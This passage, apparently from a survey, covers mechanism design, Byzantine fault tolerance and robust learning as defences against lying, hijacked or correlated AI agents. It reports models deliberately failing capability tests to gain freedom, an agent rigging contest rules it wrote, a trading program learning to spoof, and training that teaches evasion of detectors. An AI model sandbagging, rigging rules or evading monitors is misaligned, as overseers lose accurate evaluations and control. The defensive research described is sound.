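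Some auctions avoid these losses. Yokoo and colleagues showed that the VCG mechanism resists false names when the items do not make each other more valuable, for example when it sells identical units and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. The second-price auction for a single item also resists them, and *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) cites a result by Pan and colleagues that no other truthful single-item auction does under standard conditions. The first-price auction resists false names too, but bidders have to bid less than the item is worth to them. Researchers are also looking for auctions that resist false names in blockchain markets, where new names cost almost nothing. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) contains a conjecture about honest participation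 that AI proved.

### Learning from reported data

The temperature example also applies to programs that learn from data people report. A program that predicts a single number will choose the mean of the data if it minimises the sum of squared errors, and the median if it minimises the sum of absolute errors. Using absolute errors therefore makes this learner strategyproof, provided each participant supplies one number and wants the prediction to be close to it.

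Participants who supply several numbers can still gain by lying. Suppose one clinic has recorded waiting times of 1, 10 and 10 days, another has recorded 1 and 1, and each wants the prediction to fit its own records. If the prediction is the median of all five numbers, it is 1. If the first clinic changes its 1 to a 10, the prediction becomes 10, and the total error on its true records falls from 18 to 9.

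Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia published a remedy in 2010. The learner first replaces each participant's data with that participant's own median, so here it works with 10, 10, 10, 1 and 1 and predicts 10. The first clinic no longer has any reason to lie. But the clinics' total error is now 27, whereas a prediction of 1 would have given 18. Dekel and colleagues proved that the total error under this method is never more than three times the smallest possible.

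Participants still get more weight by reporting more data, so inventing records has the same effect as inventing voters. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists data sharing for machine learning among the many areas where researchers have studied false names. The method also assumes that participants want accurate predictions for their own true data, which is not the aim of someone who plants documents to make a language model produce gibberish.

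### Whose preferences the rules serve

A strategyproof rule gives an agent a reason to report its aim honestly, even if an attacker gave it that aim. Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent that wanted 24°C and makes it want 10°C. The agent honestly reports 10°C, and the median drops from 14°C to 12°C. Its owner, who still wants 24°C, is worse off.

Bidders can also be honest but mistaken. If fake reviews convince a bidder that an item worth 30 to her is worth 80, she will honestly bid 80 in a second-price auction. If the highest rival bid is 60, she wins the item, pays 60, and loses 30.

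*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends mechanism design to AI agents whose preferences may differ from their users'. The designer doesn't know what the agent wants or what it can do, and adds rewards to whatever the agent already gains from its actions. These rewards have to make it worthwhile for the agent to report honestly and to follow the instructions it then receives. Agents can understate their abilities by doing badly on tests, but can't overstate them.

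This asymmetry matters when a company tests a model to decide how much freedom to give it. If more capable models are better aligned, the company wants to give them more freedom, so these models have no reason to hide their abilities. In the simple setting that Bergemann and colleagues analyse, the company then does as well as if it knew each model's abilities and preferences. If more capable models are worse aligned, the company would want to restrict them, so they would fail the tests on purpose. The company's best policy is then to give every model the same freedom, whatever the tests show.

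With several agents, the designer can also score each agent's report against the others'. Bergemann and colleagues prove that such scoring can bring about any outcome if the agents have distinct beliefs about each other and the designer can offer unlimited rewards at no cost. They present this result as a benchmark, not a practical design.

Mechanism design could protect an owner against some hijacked agents, because it doesn't assume that an agent has the aim its owner intended. But the agent has to value the designer's rewards, and an attacker who can rewrite the agent's reward function may be able to remove those rewards from it. The agent also reports its preferences before it acts, so a hijacking in between would make the report out of date.

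### Whether participants find the honest strategy

Advertisers often leave their bidding to software that learns from results. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied two such programs, both using multiplicative weights, in repeated second-price auctions for items worth 1 to the first program's user and 0.5 to the second's. If both programs had learned to bid their users' true values, the first would have won every auction at a price of 0.5. It won nearly every auction, but paid only about 0.27 on average.

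The price is low because the first program soon bids above 0.5 every time. The second program then earns nothing whether it bids 0.1 or 0.5, so it has no incentive to raise its bids. It never learns to bid its true value, even though it has almost no regret.

Users can exploit this by lying to their own programs. Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and the other user values it at 0.5. His program will always lose if he tells it the truth, but if he claims a value of 1, it will win at an average price of about 0.27, gaining him about 0.13 each time. In first-price auctions, however, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users do best by telling their programs the truth. Their companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), warns more generally that a game's strategic properties may not hold when people play it through learning agents.

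In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024), Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues extended the negative result to other strategyproof auctions that don't use randomness. The losing program never learns to bid its true value if the winning program learns at least as fast. If the loser learns faster, it does learn to bid its true value in many auctions, including the second-price auction.

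Adding a little randomness solves the problem for every mean-based learner. Suppose that in 1% of rounds the auctioneer picks one of the two bidders at random and offers that bidder the item at a random price between 0 and 1. A bidder who values the item at 0.5 but bids 0.3 misses the profitable offers priced between 0.3 and 0.5, which lowers its payoff by an average of 0.0001 a round. Over a million rounds, the honest bid would earn 100 more than the bid of 0.3. With the step size of 0.1 used earlier, multiplicative weights would then be about 22,000 times as likely to choose the honest bid as the lower one.

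The auctioneer loses some revenue by sometimes selling to the lower bidder. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that if the same rule must apply in every round, the revenue shortfall compared with honest bidding grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power of 3/4. If the auctioneer can switch to an ordinary second-price auction at a time fixed in advance, the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the shortfall over a million rounds is about 32,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

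This remedy doesn't stop bidders from making deals outside the auction. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that learning agents that can pay each other may drive a second-price auction's revenue to zero. If one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5, the first can pay the second 0.1 to bid nothing, which leaves both better off.

Language models can read the rules and work out what to do without learning from payoffs. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in two versions of the second-price auction. In one, bidders submitted sealed bids. In the other, the price rose until only one bidder remained, so the honest strategy was to stay in until the price reached the item's value. The table shows the average gap between bids and the honest bid, as a percentage of the average honest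 bid. The researchers reconstructed the human figures from earlier experiments.

| Bidders | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | Too few bids |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.4% | No bids |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | Too few bids |

People mostly bid too much in the sealed version, and the models mostly bid too little. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, was nearly perfect. It recorded no bids in the rising-price version because it stated the best strategy instead of going through the auction step by step. Today's much stronger models probably have no trouble with auctions this simple.

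Models may also be honest for reasons unrelated to the rules. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had models report their preferences in matching mechanisms, which use ranked lists to assign pupils to schools, for example. The mechanisms generally produced better matches than free negotiation, and in two of them the models were honest much more often than people in comparable experiments. But the models did not always report more honestly under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, than under a mechanism that is not. A designer who relies on this kind of honesty has no protection against an agent whose owner tells it to lie, whereas under a strategyproof rule such an agent would gain nothing by lying.

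### A designer who keeps to the rules

A second-price auction protects bidders from each other but not from the seller. Suppose the two highest bids are 100 and 60. The seller can claim that the second bid was 95 and charge 95, and the winner has no way to check. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so they know the price is right, but bidders have to guess how much to bid. The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li showed in 2020 that no revenue-maximising auction can have sealed bids, be strategyproof and also prevent the seller from profiting by undetected cheating. A public auction with a rising price can be strategyproof and prevent such cheating, but bidders have to attend throughout.

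*Dynamic First Price Auctions Robust to Heterogeneous Buyers* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2019) points out that buyers of online advertising often can't verify whether a seller followed the announced rules. Some buyers therefore ignore the rules and learn from their results, which exposes them to sellers who change prices partway through. The paper presents a first-price auction that earns a constant fraction of the best achievable revenue from any mixture of buyers who learn and buyers who plan ahead. This guarantee covers the seller's revenue and does not protect buyers who distrust the seller.

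The designer may also be one of the participants, like the agent in Anthropic's shared codebase that chose contest criteria to favour Rust. The other agents could have followed the rules and still lost, because that agent manipulated the contest when it wrote the rules.

### Someone to set the rules

Charging participants for the harm they cause others, as VCG payments do, would solve the fisheries problem. In that example, an extra tonne left a fleet 0.7 ahead and cost the other nine a total of 2.7, so a fleet that had to pay that 2.7 would lose 2 by landing the tonne. But somebody has to measure the catch and collect the money, and in international waters there may be nobody with the authority to do so.

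An agent that reads web pages and email deals with people who never agreed to take part in a mechanism. Its owner can decide what the agent does with a message, but can't fine a stranger for sending a dishonest one.

Marketplaces and AI companies can set rules on their own platforms, and researchers have begun to design mechanisms for language models on such platforms. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes an auction in which several models write a text together. Each model submits a bid and its probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the mechanism combines the probabilities and charges the models.

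*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proposes an auction in which models compete to do a job. Each model reports the value it expects to deliver minus its cost. Suppose one model expects to deliver $0.90 of value at a cost of $0.20, and another expects to deliver $0.70 at a cost of $0.10. The first wins, with a surplus of $0.70 against $0.60, and keeps the $0.10 difference. As in a second-price auction, honest reporting is the best strategy, but only if the model's estimate of its own quality is taken as correct. An overconfident model will report too much even when it reports honestly.

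### Which failures the field covers

By the standard set at the beginning, mechanism design addresses misrepresented preferences when a trusted designer sets the rules and participants can't take part under extra names. Learning agents can meet its assumptions about participants in simple auctions, either by reasoning about the rules or with the help of some added randomness. Mechanism design can also prevent coordination failures when someone has the power to charge participants for the harm they cause. It offers protection against false names too, but often has to sacrifice efficiency to do so.

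An agent that understands a second-price auction has some protection against steering. It can bid its true value from the first round without needing to learn from past payoffs, so a manipulator can't mislead it by changing those payoffs. This works only while the rules stay the same.

An incentive to report preferences honestly does not help with the other failures. A hijacked agent reports its new aim honestly, and a bidder who has seen fake reviews, or only the favorable ones, honestly bids too much. An opponent who traps KataGo with a ring of stones obeys the rules of Go. Manheim remarks that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms only in some cases, and that algorithmic game theory has results on why, and on how to build mechanisms that prevent exploitation. For misreported preferences, that remark is more accurate than his broader claim that existing research does not address such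 failures.

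## Systems that tolerate faulty or hijacked participants

Rewards for honesty don't influence a participant that doesn't value them, such as a hijacked or broken agent. Nash equilibrium doesn't protect against such participants either, because it doesn't limit how much the others lose if one participant acts against its own interest.

Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a bargaining group. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is a Nash equilibrium, and no coalition of any size can gain by leaving. But suppose there are 100 participants and each has a 1% chance of crashing, which counts as leaving. A participant who stays then averages only about 0.74, because all 99 others have to keep working, so leaving for a certain 1 is better.

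### Reaching agreement when some participants lie

Computer scientists who design fault-tolerant systems usually assume nothing about what a faulty participant wants. Halpern (2008) explains in *Computer Science and Game Theory* that an attacker's payoffs are hard to specify, because one attacker may want to delay a decision and another to cause disagreement. A participant with a Byzantine fault may therefore do anything, including lying and colluding with other faulty participants. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if the remaining participants can still agree.

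The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can also send each other messages. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes this impossible. Consider two situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat.
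- The commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully reports this.

The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack when the commander is loyal, so he also attacks when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever the first lieutenant reports. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

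A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received and then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two correct versions each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and so make the same choice.

In general, n participants can tolerate t faulty ones only if n is at least 3t + 1. For example, six generals can't tolerate two traitors among them, because three can't tolerate one. If six could, three generals could tolerate one traitor by each playing two of the six parts.

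This limit applies when a recipient knows who sent a message but can't check what the sender says about other people's messages. If the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge his signature, the second lieutenant can't invent an order to retreat. Similarly, a hijacked agent can still sign its own lies, but it can't misquote anyone else. Lamport and colleagues showed that signatures make the problem solvable with any number of traitors.

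### Equilibria that withstand coalitions and faults

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) combined this approach with game theory. A set of strategies is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can change its strategies together in a way that benefits any of its members. It is t-immune if up to t players can do anything without making the others worse off. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune and stays k-resilient whatever those t players do. A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust.

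In the bargaining game, staying is k-resilient for every k but not 1-immune. A player who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do, and members of a coalition that stays get 0 as long as at least one other player leaves. Everyone leaving is therefore a (k,t)-robust equilibrium whenever k + t is less than the number of players, but each player gets half as much as when everyone stays. Leaving is also the maximin strategy, so robustness here means giving up a higher payoff, as playing safe did in earlier examples.

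Some games have no robust equilibrium. Suppose each player has a button, and anyone who presses it loses 1 point and takes 10 points from every other player. In the only Nash equilibrium, nobody presses it, but one faulty player still can. The others can't prevent the loss by changing their strategies, so the designer has to remove the button or restrict access to it.

A trusted mediator often makes robust equilibria possible. The generals' problem is easy with a mediator, because the commander can give it his order and it passes the order to everyone. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, worked out when players can replace a mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. The last column of the table gives the smallest group that can do this while withstanding one self-interested player and one who may behave arbitrarily.

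| What the players have | Condition | Smallest group for k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Knowledge of each other's payoffs, and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| A channel that everyone hears | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted list of everyone's keys | n > k + t | 3 |

In the last three rows, the replacement is approximate, so a player may still gain a tiny amount by deviating. Groups smaller than the sizes listed fail in some games, but not all. The results also assume that messages arrive on schedule. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) allows messages to take arbitrarily long, and one of its results requires n > 3k + 4t, or at least eight players in this case.

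Whether a hijacked agent counts towards k or t depends on what the owner knows about the hijacker. Abraham and colleagues point out that one player may control several others, so their definition of resilience requires that no member of a coalition gains, even if the rest lose. If a known participant with known payoffs has taken over two agents, the three form a coalition and count towards k. If nobody knows what the hijacker wants, the hijacked agents count towards t, and tolerating them usually requires a larger group.

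### Learning from several sources when some lie

Participants who vote can protect themselves by following the majority, but a learner often has to combine numbers. In distributed learning, many machines each calculate from their own data how a shared model's parameters should change, and a central machine combines their answers. Suppose five honest machines report that a parameter should rise by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two dishonest machines report −20. The mean is −5, so a central machine that used it would lower the parameter instead of raising it. The median is 0.9, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest reports and averages the rest.

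Both methods fail once the liars are in the majority, as the phones were in the fake traffic jam. They leave some error even when the liars are few. If the liars in the example had reported 0.8 instead of −20, the result would still have been 0.9 instead of the honest average of 1.0, and nobody would have noticed anything odd about their reports.

Such small errors add up across parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters, only 100 of which should change, each by 1. The correct change, measured as a distance, is √100 = 10. If the liars shift every median by 0.1, the total error is 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100, ten times as large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weak assumptions about the data, the error of both methods must grow with the square root of the number of parameters. It proposes estimators that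 avoid this growth by considering all parameters together.

Small lies also work in practice. Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that if 20% of machines were corrupt, their false reports could cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50% while staying within the normal spread. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) deals with liars who trap the model at a point where the correct change is close to zero, even though better settings exist. Honest reports there barely favour any direction, so small lies can outweigh them.

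Adding machines doesn't remove the liars' influence if their share stays the same. Leaving out constants and minor factors, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the error of the trimmed mean as

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where α is the share of faulty machines, m the number of machines and n the number of examples on each. With 10% faulty machines and 10,000 examples on each, going from 100 machines to 10,000 cuts the second term from 0.001 to 0.0001. The first term stays at 0.001.

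### Exploiting one opponent safely

A learner with a single opponent has no majority to rely on. In a two-player zero-sum game it can play its maximin strategy, but this gains little from an opponent's mistakes. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found a way to exploit some mistakes without giving up the maximin guarantee. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes how their method keeps a running total of the opponent's "gifts", which are moves that lower the opponent's payoff even against safe play. The learner risks no more than this total.

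Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, and the opponent can also pass, which loses it 1. A learner that chooses among its three moves at random averages 0 against rock, paper or scissors, and gains 1 when the opponent passes. After one pass, the learner can risk this gift of 1. If it thinks the opponent plays scissors too often, it can now play rock. If the opponent plays paper, the learner loses the gift and goes back to random play. If the opponent plays scissors, the learner has 2 to risk. An opponent that passes as bait can therefore win back only what it lost by passing.

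Lucky wins don't count as gifts. Suppose a learner playing rock-paper-scissors chooses randomly in the first round, then plays rock if it won and chooses randomly otherwise. An opponent who knows this plays paper after losing. The learner wins the first round a third of the time, but then always loses the second. If it loses or ties the first round, it breaks even on average in the second. Its expected total over the two rounds is −1/3, below the 0 it could have guaranteed.

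Strict safety can also rule out all exploitation. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no move loses on average to random play, so there are no gifts. A strictly safe learner therefore can't exploit even an opponent who always plays rock, though a learner that accepts a small fixed risk can. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends this idea to games with more players by assuming that each opponent does the worst possible damage with some fixed probability and otherwise acts in its own interest. This accounts for hijacked participants, but the learner has to guess how likely they are.

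### Faulty members in groups of language models

Many systems of language-model agents have none of these protections. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) notes that most existing frameworks treat errors as accidental and don't consider malicious members.

The damage one bad agent does to a system depends on whether any other agent does the same work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

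| Structure | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Linear (each agent passes its work to the next) | 23.7% |
| Flat (agents discuss the work as equals) | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical (a higher-level agent assesses the others' work) | 5.5% |

The researchers attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience partly to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of each answer. Having several versions to compare may matter more than the hierarchy itself. In one of the linear systems, for example, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. The researchers also tested only two systems of each kind, and the systems differed in other ways. Telling agents to challenge the messages they received and adding an agent to inspect messages recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems where the researchers tried this.

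Systems that hand a task from agent to agent without central control are especially vulnerable. Laws and Lazou (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, found that one malicious agent could make up to 100% of tasks fail or multiply token use by up to 7.7. Their defence keeps a cryptographic record of every action, which an auditor uses to identify the malicious agent so that the owner can remove it. Voting, by contrast, would require several agents to do each part of the task.

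A stronger model and some redundancy can make the damage very small. In *TopoDIM* (2026), a study of how to connect agents, the coding-test score of a debating group running GPT-OSS-120B fell by 1.2 points when one agent was sabotaged. The loss was 0.3 points with the study's own design, which adapts the connections to the task.

Agents also need a way to weigh each other's answers that a liar can't influence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of seven agents with one malicious member that always claimed full confidence. When agents weighted answers by claimed confidence, average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from about 69% to between 14% and 37%, depending on which agents could talk to each other. When each agent scored the answers itself and discarded some that it rated below its own, accuracy ended between 66% and 70%.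 The test used only 30 questions, but the difference is large enough to matter.

Betting is another way to weigh answers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared a debate among ten copies of a small Llama model with a market in which the copies bet on one of two answers. A single agent was right 70.2% of the time.

| Malicious agents out of ten | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with a market |
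|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 67.3% | 59.2% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| 9 | 44.0% | 59.6% |

Debate did better than the market when most agents were honest, but worse when most were malicious. With nine malicious agents, the market's accuracy rose to about 75% when the researchers had those agents skip bets against a strong consensus, which are expensive. But an attacker willing to lose money has no reason to skip those bets.

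Language models are also unreliable at reaching agreement by conversation. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of small Qwen models had to agree on one of the numbers their members started with. With no malicious agents, they succeeded in only 41.6% of runs, although a rule such as "take the lowest number" would always have worked. Merely warning the larger model that malicious agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When malicious agents were present, they mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to a wrong number. Developers can avoid many of these failures by having the models submit votes and letting ordinary software run the voting.

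### When copies fail together

Voting software can work perfectly and still approve a bad decision if enough honest voters make the same mistake. Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors can change a majority decision only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This argument fails if the loyal generals have all made the same mistake. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that all follow the voting rules but together approve a change that breaches a security boundary. In a system of ten agents that requires seven votes for approval and allows for three hijacked agents, a bad change can pass if the three hijacked agents vote for it and four honest agents mistakenly do the same.

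Researchers disagree about whether the theory assumes that faults are independent. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) argues that it does so implicitly. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) in effect replies that the guarantees require only a limit on the number of faulty members, even if those members collude. It adds that the guarantees don't cover correct members misled by the same evidence. The second paper is right about the theorems, but independence still matters when an owner decides how many faults to allow for. A group of seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones. When each agent has a 5% chance of being faulty, three or more will be faulty about 0.4% of the time if the faults are independent, but 5% of the time if all seven always fail together.

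Copies of one language model are closer to the second case. A hostile text that hijacks one copy is likely to work on the others, and copies also share honest mistakes. Begin and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of their Llama agents were correlated (0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones) and found a correlation of 0.70. They then estimated how many independent agents a group of N was worth:

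Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more copies never raises that number above 1.43. In markets of 5 to 40 honest agents, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, no better than one agent alone.

Training seems to be part of the cause. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to give answers that people or other judges prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

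Some of this correlation would appear in any group, because some questions are harder than others. The test's focus on common misconceptions may also have raised the figure. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree too much depends on what one would expect of independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. This argument applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The study defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who knew the exact odds of every event would have perfectly correlated errors. The high figures therefore don't prove that the models share a flaw. The flat accuracy in Begin and colleagues' markets is better evidence, because it shows directly that extra copies didn't help.

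Mixing models helps somewhat. In Begin and colleagues' tests, the correlation between different small models was 0.40, so ten agents were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

An owner who wants a system to survive the failure of any one model should therefore count all copies of a model as one participant. If trusted software counts the votes, three models with equal votes are enough, because two can outvote the third. If the agents have to reach agreement through unsigned messages, they need four models under the 3t + 1 rule. In both cases the other models have to be right, and they won't be if they all rely on the same false web page, so the owner needs separate sources of evidence as well as separate models.

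## Penalties, deposits and verified identity

Voting and fault-tolerant protocols work regardless of what the faulty participants want, but most fail when too many participants are faulty. Penalties can work without an honest majority if cheats have something to lose and an inspector catches them often enough that cheating leaves them worse off on average.

Suppose cheating gains an agent 1,000 and the inspector catches 2% of cheats. The fine must be above 50,000 for the expected fine to exceed the gain. If a cheat can lose only a deposit of 5,000, the inspector must catch at least 20% of cheats for the expected loss to match the gain. If the inspector can also take back the gain from cheats it catches, the fine needed falls to 49,000 and the catch rate needed falls to about 17%.

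Higher fines can replace inspections, which cost money, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968. This works only up to the offender's wealth (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008, in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*). Lawyers call someone who can't pay in full "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is about such people. An anonymous AI agent is an extreme case, because it may own nothing except its deposit.

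Inspection mistakes also weaken deterrence. Suppose the inspector clears 10% of the cheats and penalises 10% of the honest participants it inspects. Inspecting 20% of transactions is no longer enough, because honest participants risk a penalty too. If the inspector checks 25%, a cheat expects to lose 1,125 and an honest participant 125, and the difference of 1,000 equals the gain from cheating.

### Why inspections have to be random

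An inspector who checks every fifth transaction also inspects 20% of them, but a cheat who notices the pattern will cheat in the other four. The table shows why no predictable choice works. An inspection costs the inspector 100, and catching a cheat is worth 2,000. Each cell of the table lists the participant's payoff first.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheat** | −4,000, 1,900 | 1,000, 0 |
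| **Be honest** | 0, −100 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always inspects, nobody cheats and the inspections waste money, but if it then stops, everyone cheats. In the only equilibrium, both sides act randomly. The inspector checks 20% of transactions, which makes cheating and honesty equally good for participants, and participants cheat 5% of the time, which makes inspecting just worth its cost.

The 5% cheating rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs, so doubling the deposit to 10,000 halves the inspection rate but leaves cheating unchanged. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, found that the penalty can affect cheating when finite groups of participants and inspectors imitate their more successful peers. High penalties and penalties barely above the gain from cheating both suppressed it, while moderate ones worked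 worst. When inspectors were very rare, the size of the penalty made no difference.

An inspector can do better by committing to a random plan, as the row player did in Conitzer's game. If it credibly commits to checking 21% of transactions, a cheater would lose 50 on average, so participants stay honest. The inspector then catches nobody and spends an average of 21 per transaction. That is worthwhile if each cheat would do 1,000 of damage, because cheating on 5% of transactions would cause an average loss of 50 per transaction. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that commitment also works for an inspector with a limited number of visits. The other side obeys the rules as long as visits remain, even if it counts them.

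### Intent when a program found the strategy

US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel, so a prosecutor has to prove that intent. The evidence against the trader Michael Coscia included the design of his program. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* reports that the program cancelled large orders whenever they risked being filled, and that its programmer testified to being told to make it act "like a decoy". A federal appeals court upheld Coscia's conviction in 2017. In 2025 the same court held in another case that spoofing is also fraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

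The Q-learning program in Byrd's simulation learned to spoof without being instructed to. Byrd notes that the US futures regulator does not treat reckless trading as spoofing, and suggests that a program's inadvertent spoofing may therefore be legal. An owner who reads the trading record and keeps the program running would probably find it harder to deny intent.

Fines are also a poor way to teach a program that learns only from its payoffs. With a 2% detection rate, it has an even chance of cheating 34 times and gaining 34,000 before its first fine. Byrd instead applies the penalty during training. The program's reward for a profitable trade shrinks in proportion to its score on the spoofing detector, so a profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.755 counts as $245. Byrd also tried using the score to make suspicious actions less likely. The program stayed profitable but gave up the larger profits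 from spoofing. However, training against a detector can teach a program to avoid detection.

### Testing controls on a simulated exchange

A broker can block suspicious orders without proving intent. Nandi and colleagues used TradeGauntlet, their simulated exchange, to compare gates, which reject orders before they reach the market, with detectors, which raise alerts afterwards. One gate checked each order separately and rejected any that was more than twice the normal quantity at the best prices. A stricter version also capped the total of a trader's unfilled orders on each side of the book. Both could block traders who cancelled more than 90% of their orders.

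In an experiment by Nandi and colleagues, a scripted spoofer split its fake order into six smaller ones. A gate that checked each order separately let them all through, but a detector that added them up raised an alert in every session. The researchers then used a search program to look for order schedules that profited from moving the price without causing alerts. With no gate and a strong price response, the search program achieved about 81% of the scripted spoofer's gain and set off no alerts in 100 new sessions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to design such schedules in all 240 rounds, but one model's refusal doesn't prevent people or search programs from designing them.

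The table shows how much the searched schedules gained per session. The unit is one price step on one lot of shares.

| Control | Strong price response | Response fitted to Microsoft shares | Response fitted to Intel shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.78 | 2.84 | 2.00 |
| Checks on each order | 8.24 | 3.14 | 2.68 |
| Total capped at twice the normal quantity | 6.14 | 2.68 | 2.00 |
| Total capped at the normal quantity | 3.32 | 1.37 | 1.10 |

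Some gains rose under a gate because the search happened to find a better schedule. Longer searches found more profitable schedules for the market without gates. Compared with the gains from those schedules, the best gains were 37% to 44% lower under the looser cap and 59% to 67% lower under the tighter one. The looser cap reduced gains by less when only orders near the best price could move the market. The schedules lost money overall because their real trades cost more than the fake orders recovered.

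The looser cap hardly affected traders who were carrying out a large purchase or sale. One patient market maker (a trader who offers both to buy and to sell) lost 31% of its volume, with no clear change in profit. Blocking frequent cancellations reduced a large market maker's volume by 9%. The tighter cap shut out both market makers almost entirely, and one trader with a large order completed 20 percentage points less of it.

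A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 sessions with searched schedules, but its training examples included schedules of the same kind. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by the honest large market maker. If that trader forfeited a deposit of 5,000 for each alert, it would lose 750 a session on average, so alerts like these should lead to a review before any penalty.

A lack of alerts can also be misleading. If a gate caps orders at twice the normal quantity and a detector reacts only at three times that quantity, the detector will never raise an alert, whether or not it works.

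### What an agent's identity would attest

An exchange knows its members and can fine them, but an agent dealing with strangers first has to find out who would pay if something went wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), recommends binding each agent to a person or organisation that others can verify. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the algorithm, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a record of who is liable. The fingerprints could help reveal that an operator has put a different model behind a trusted name.

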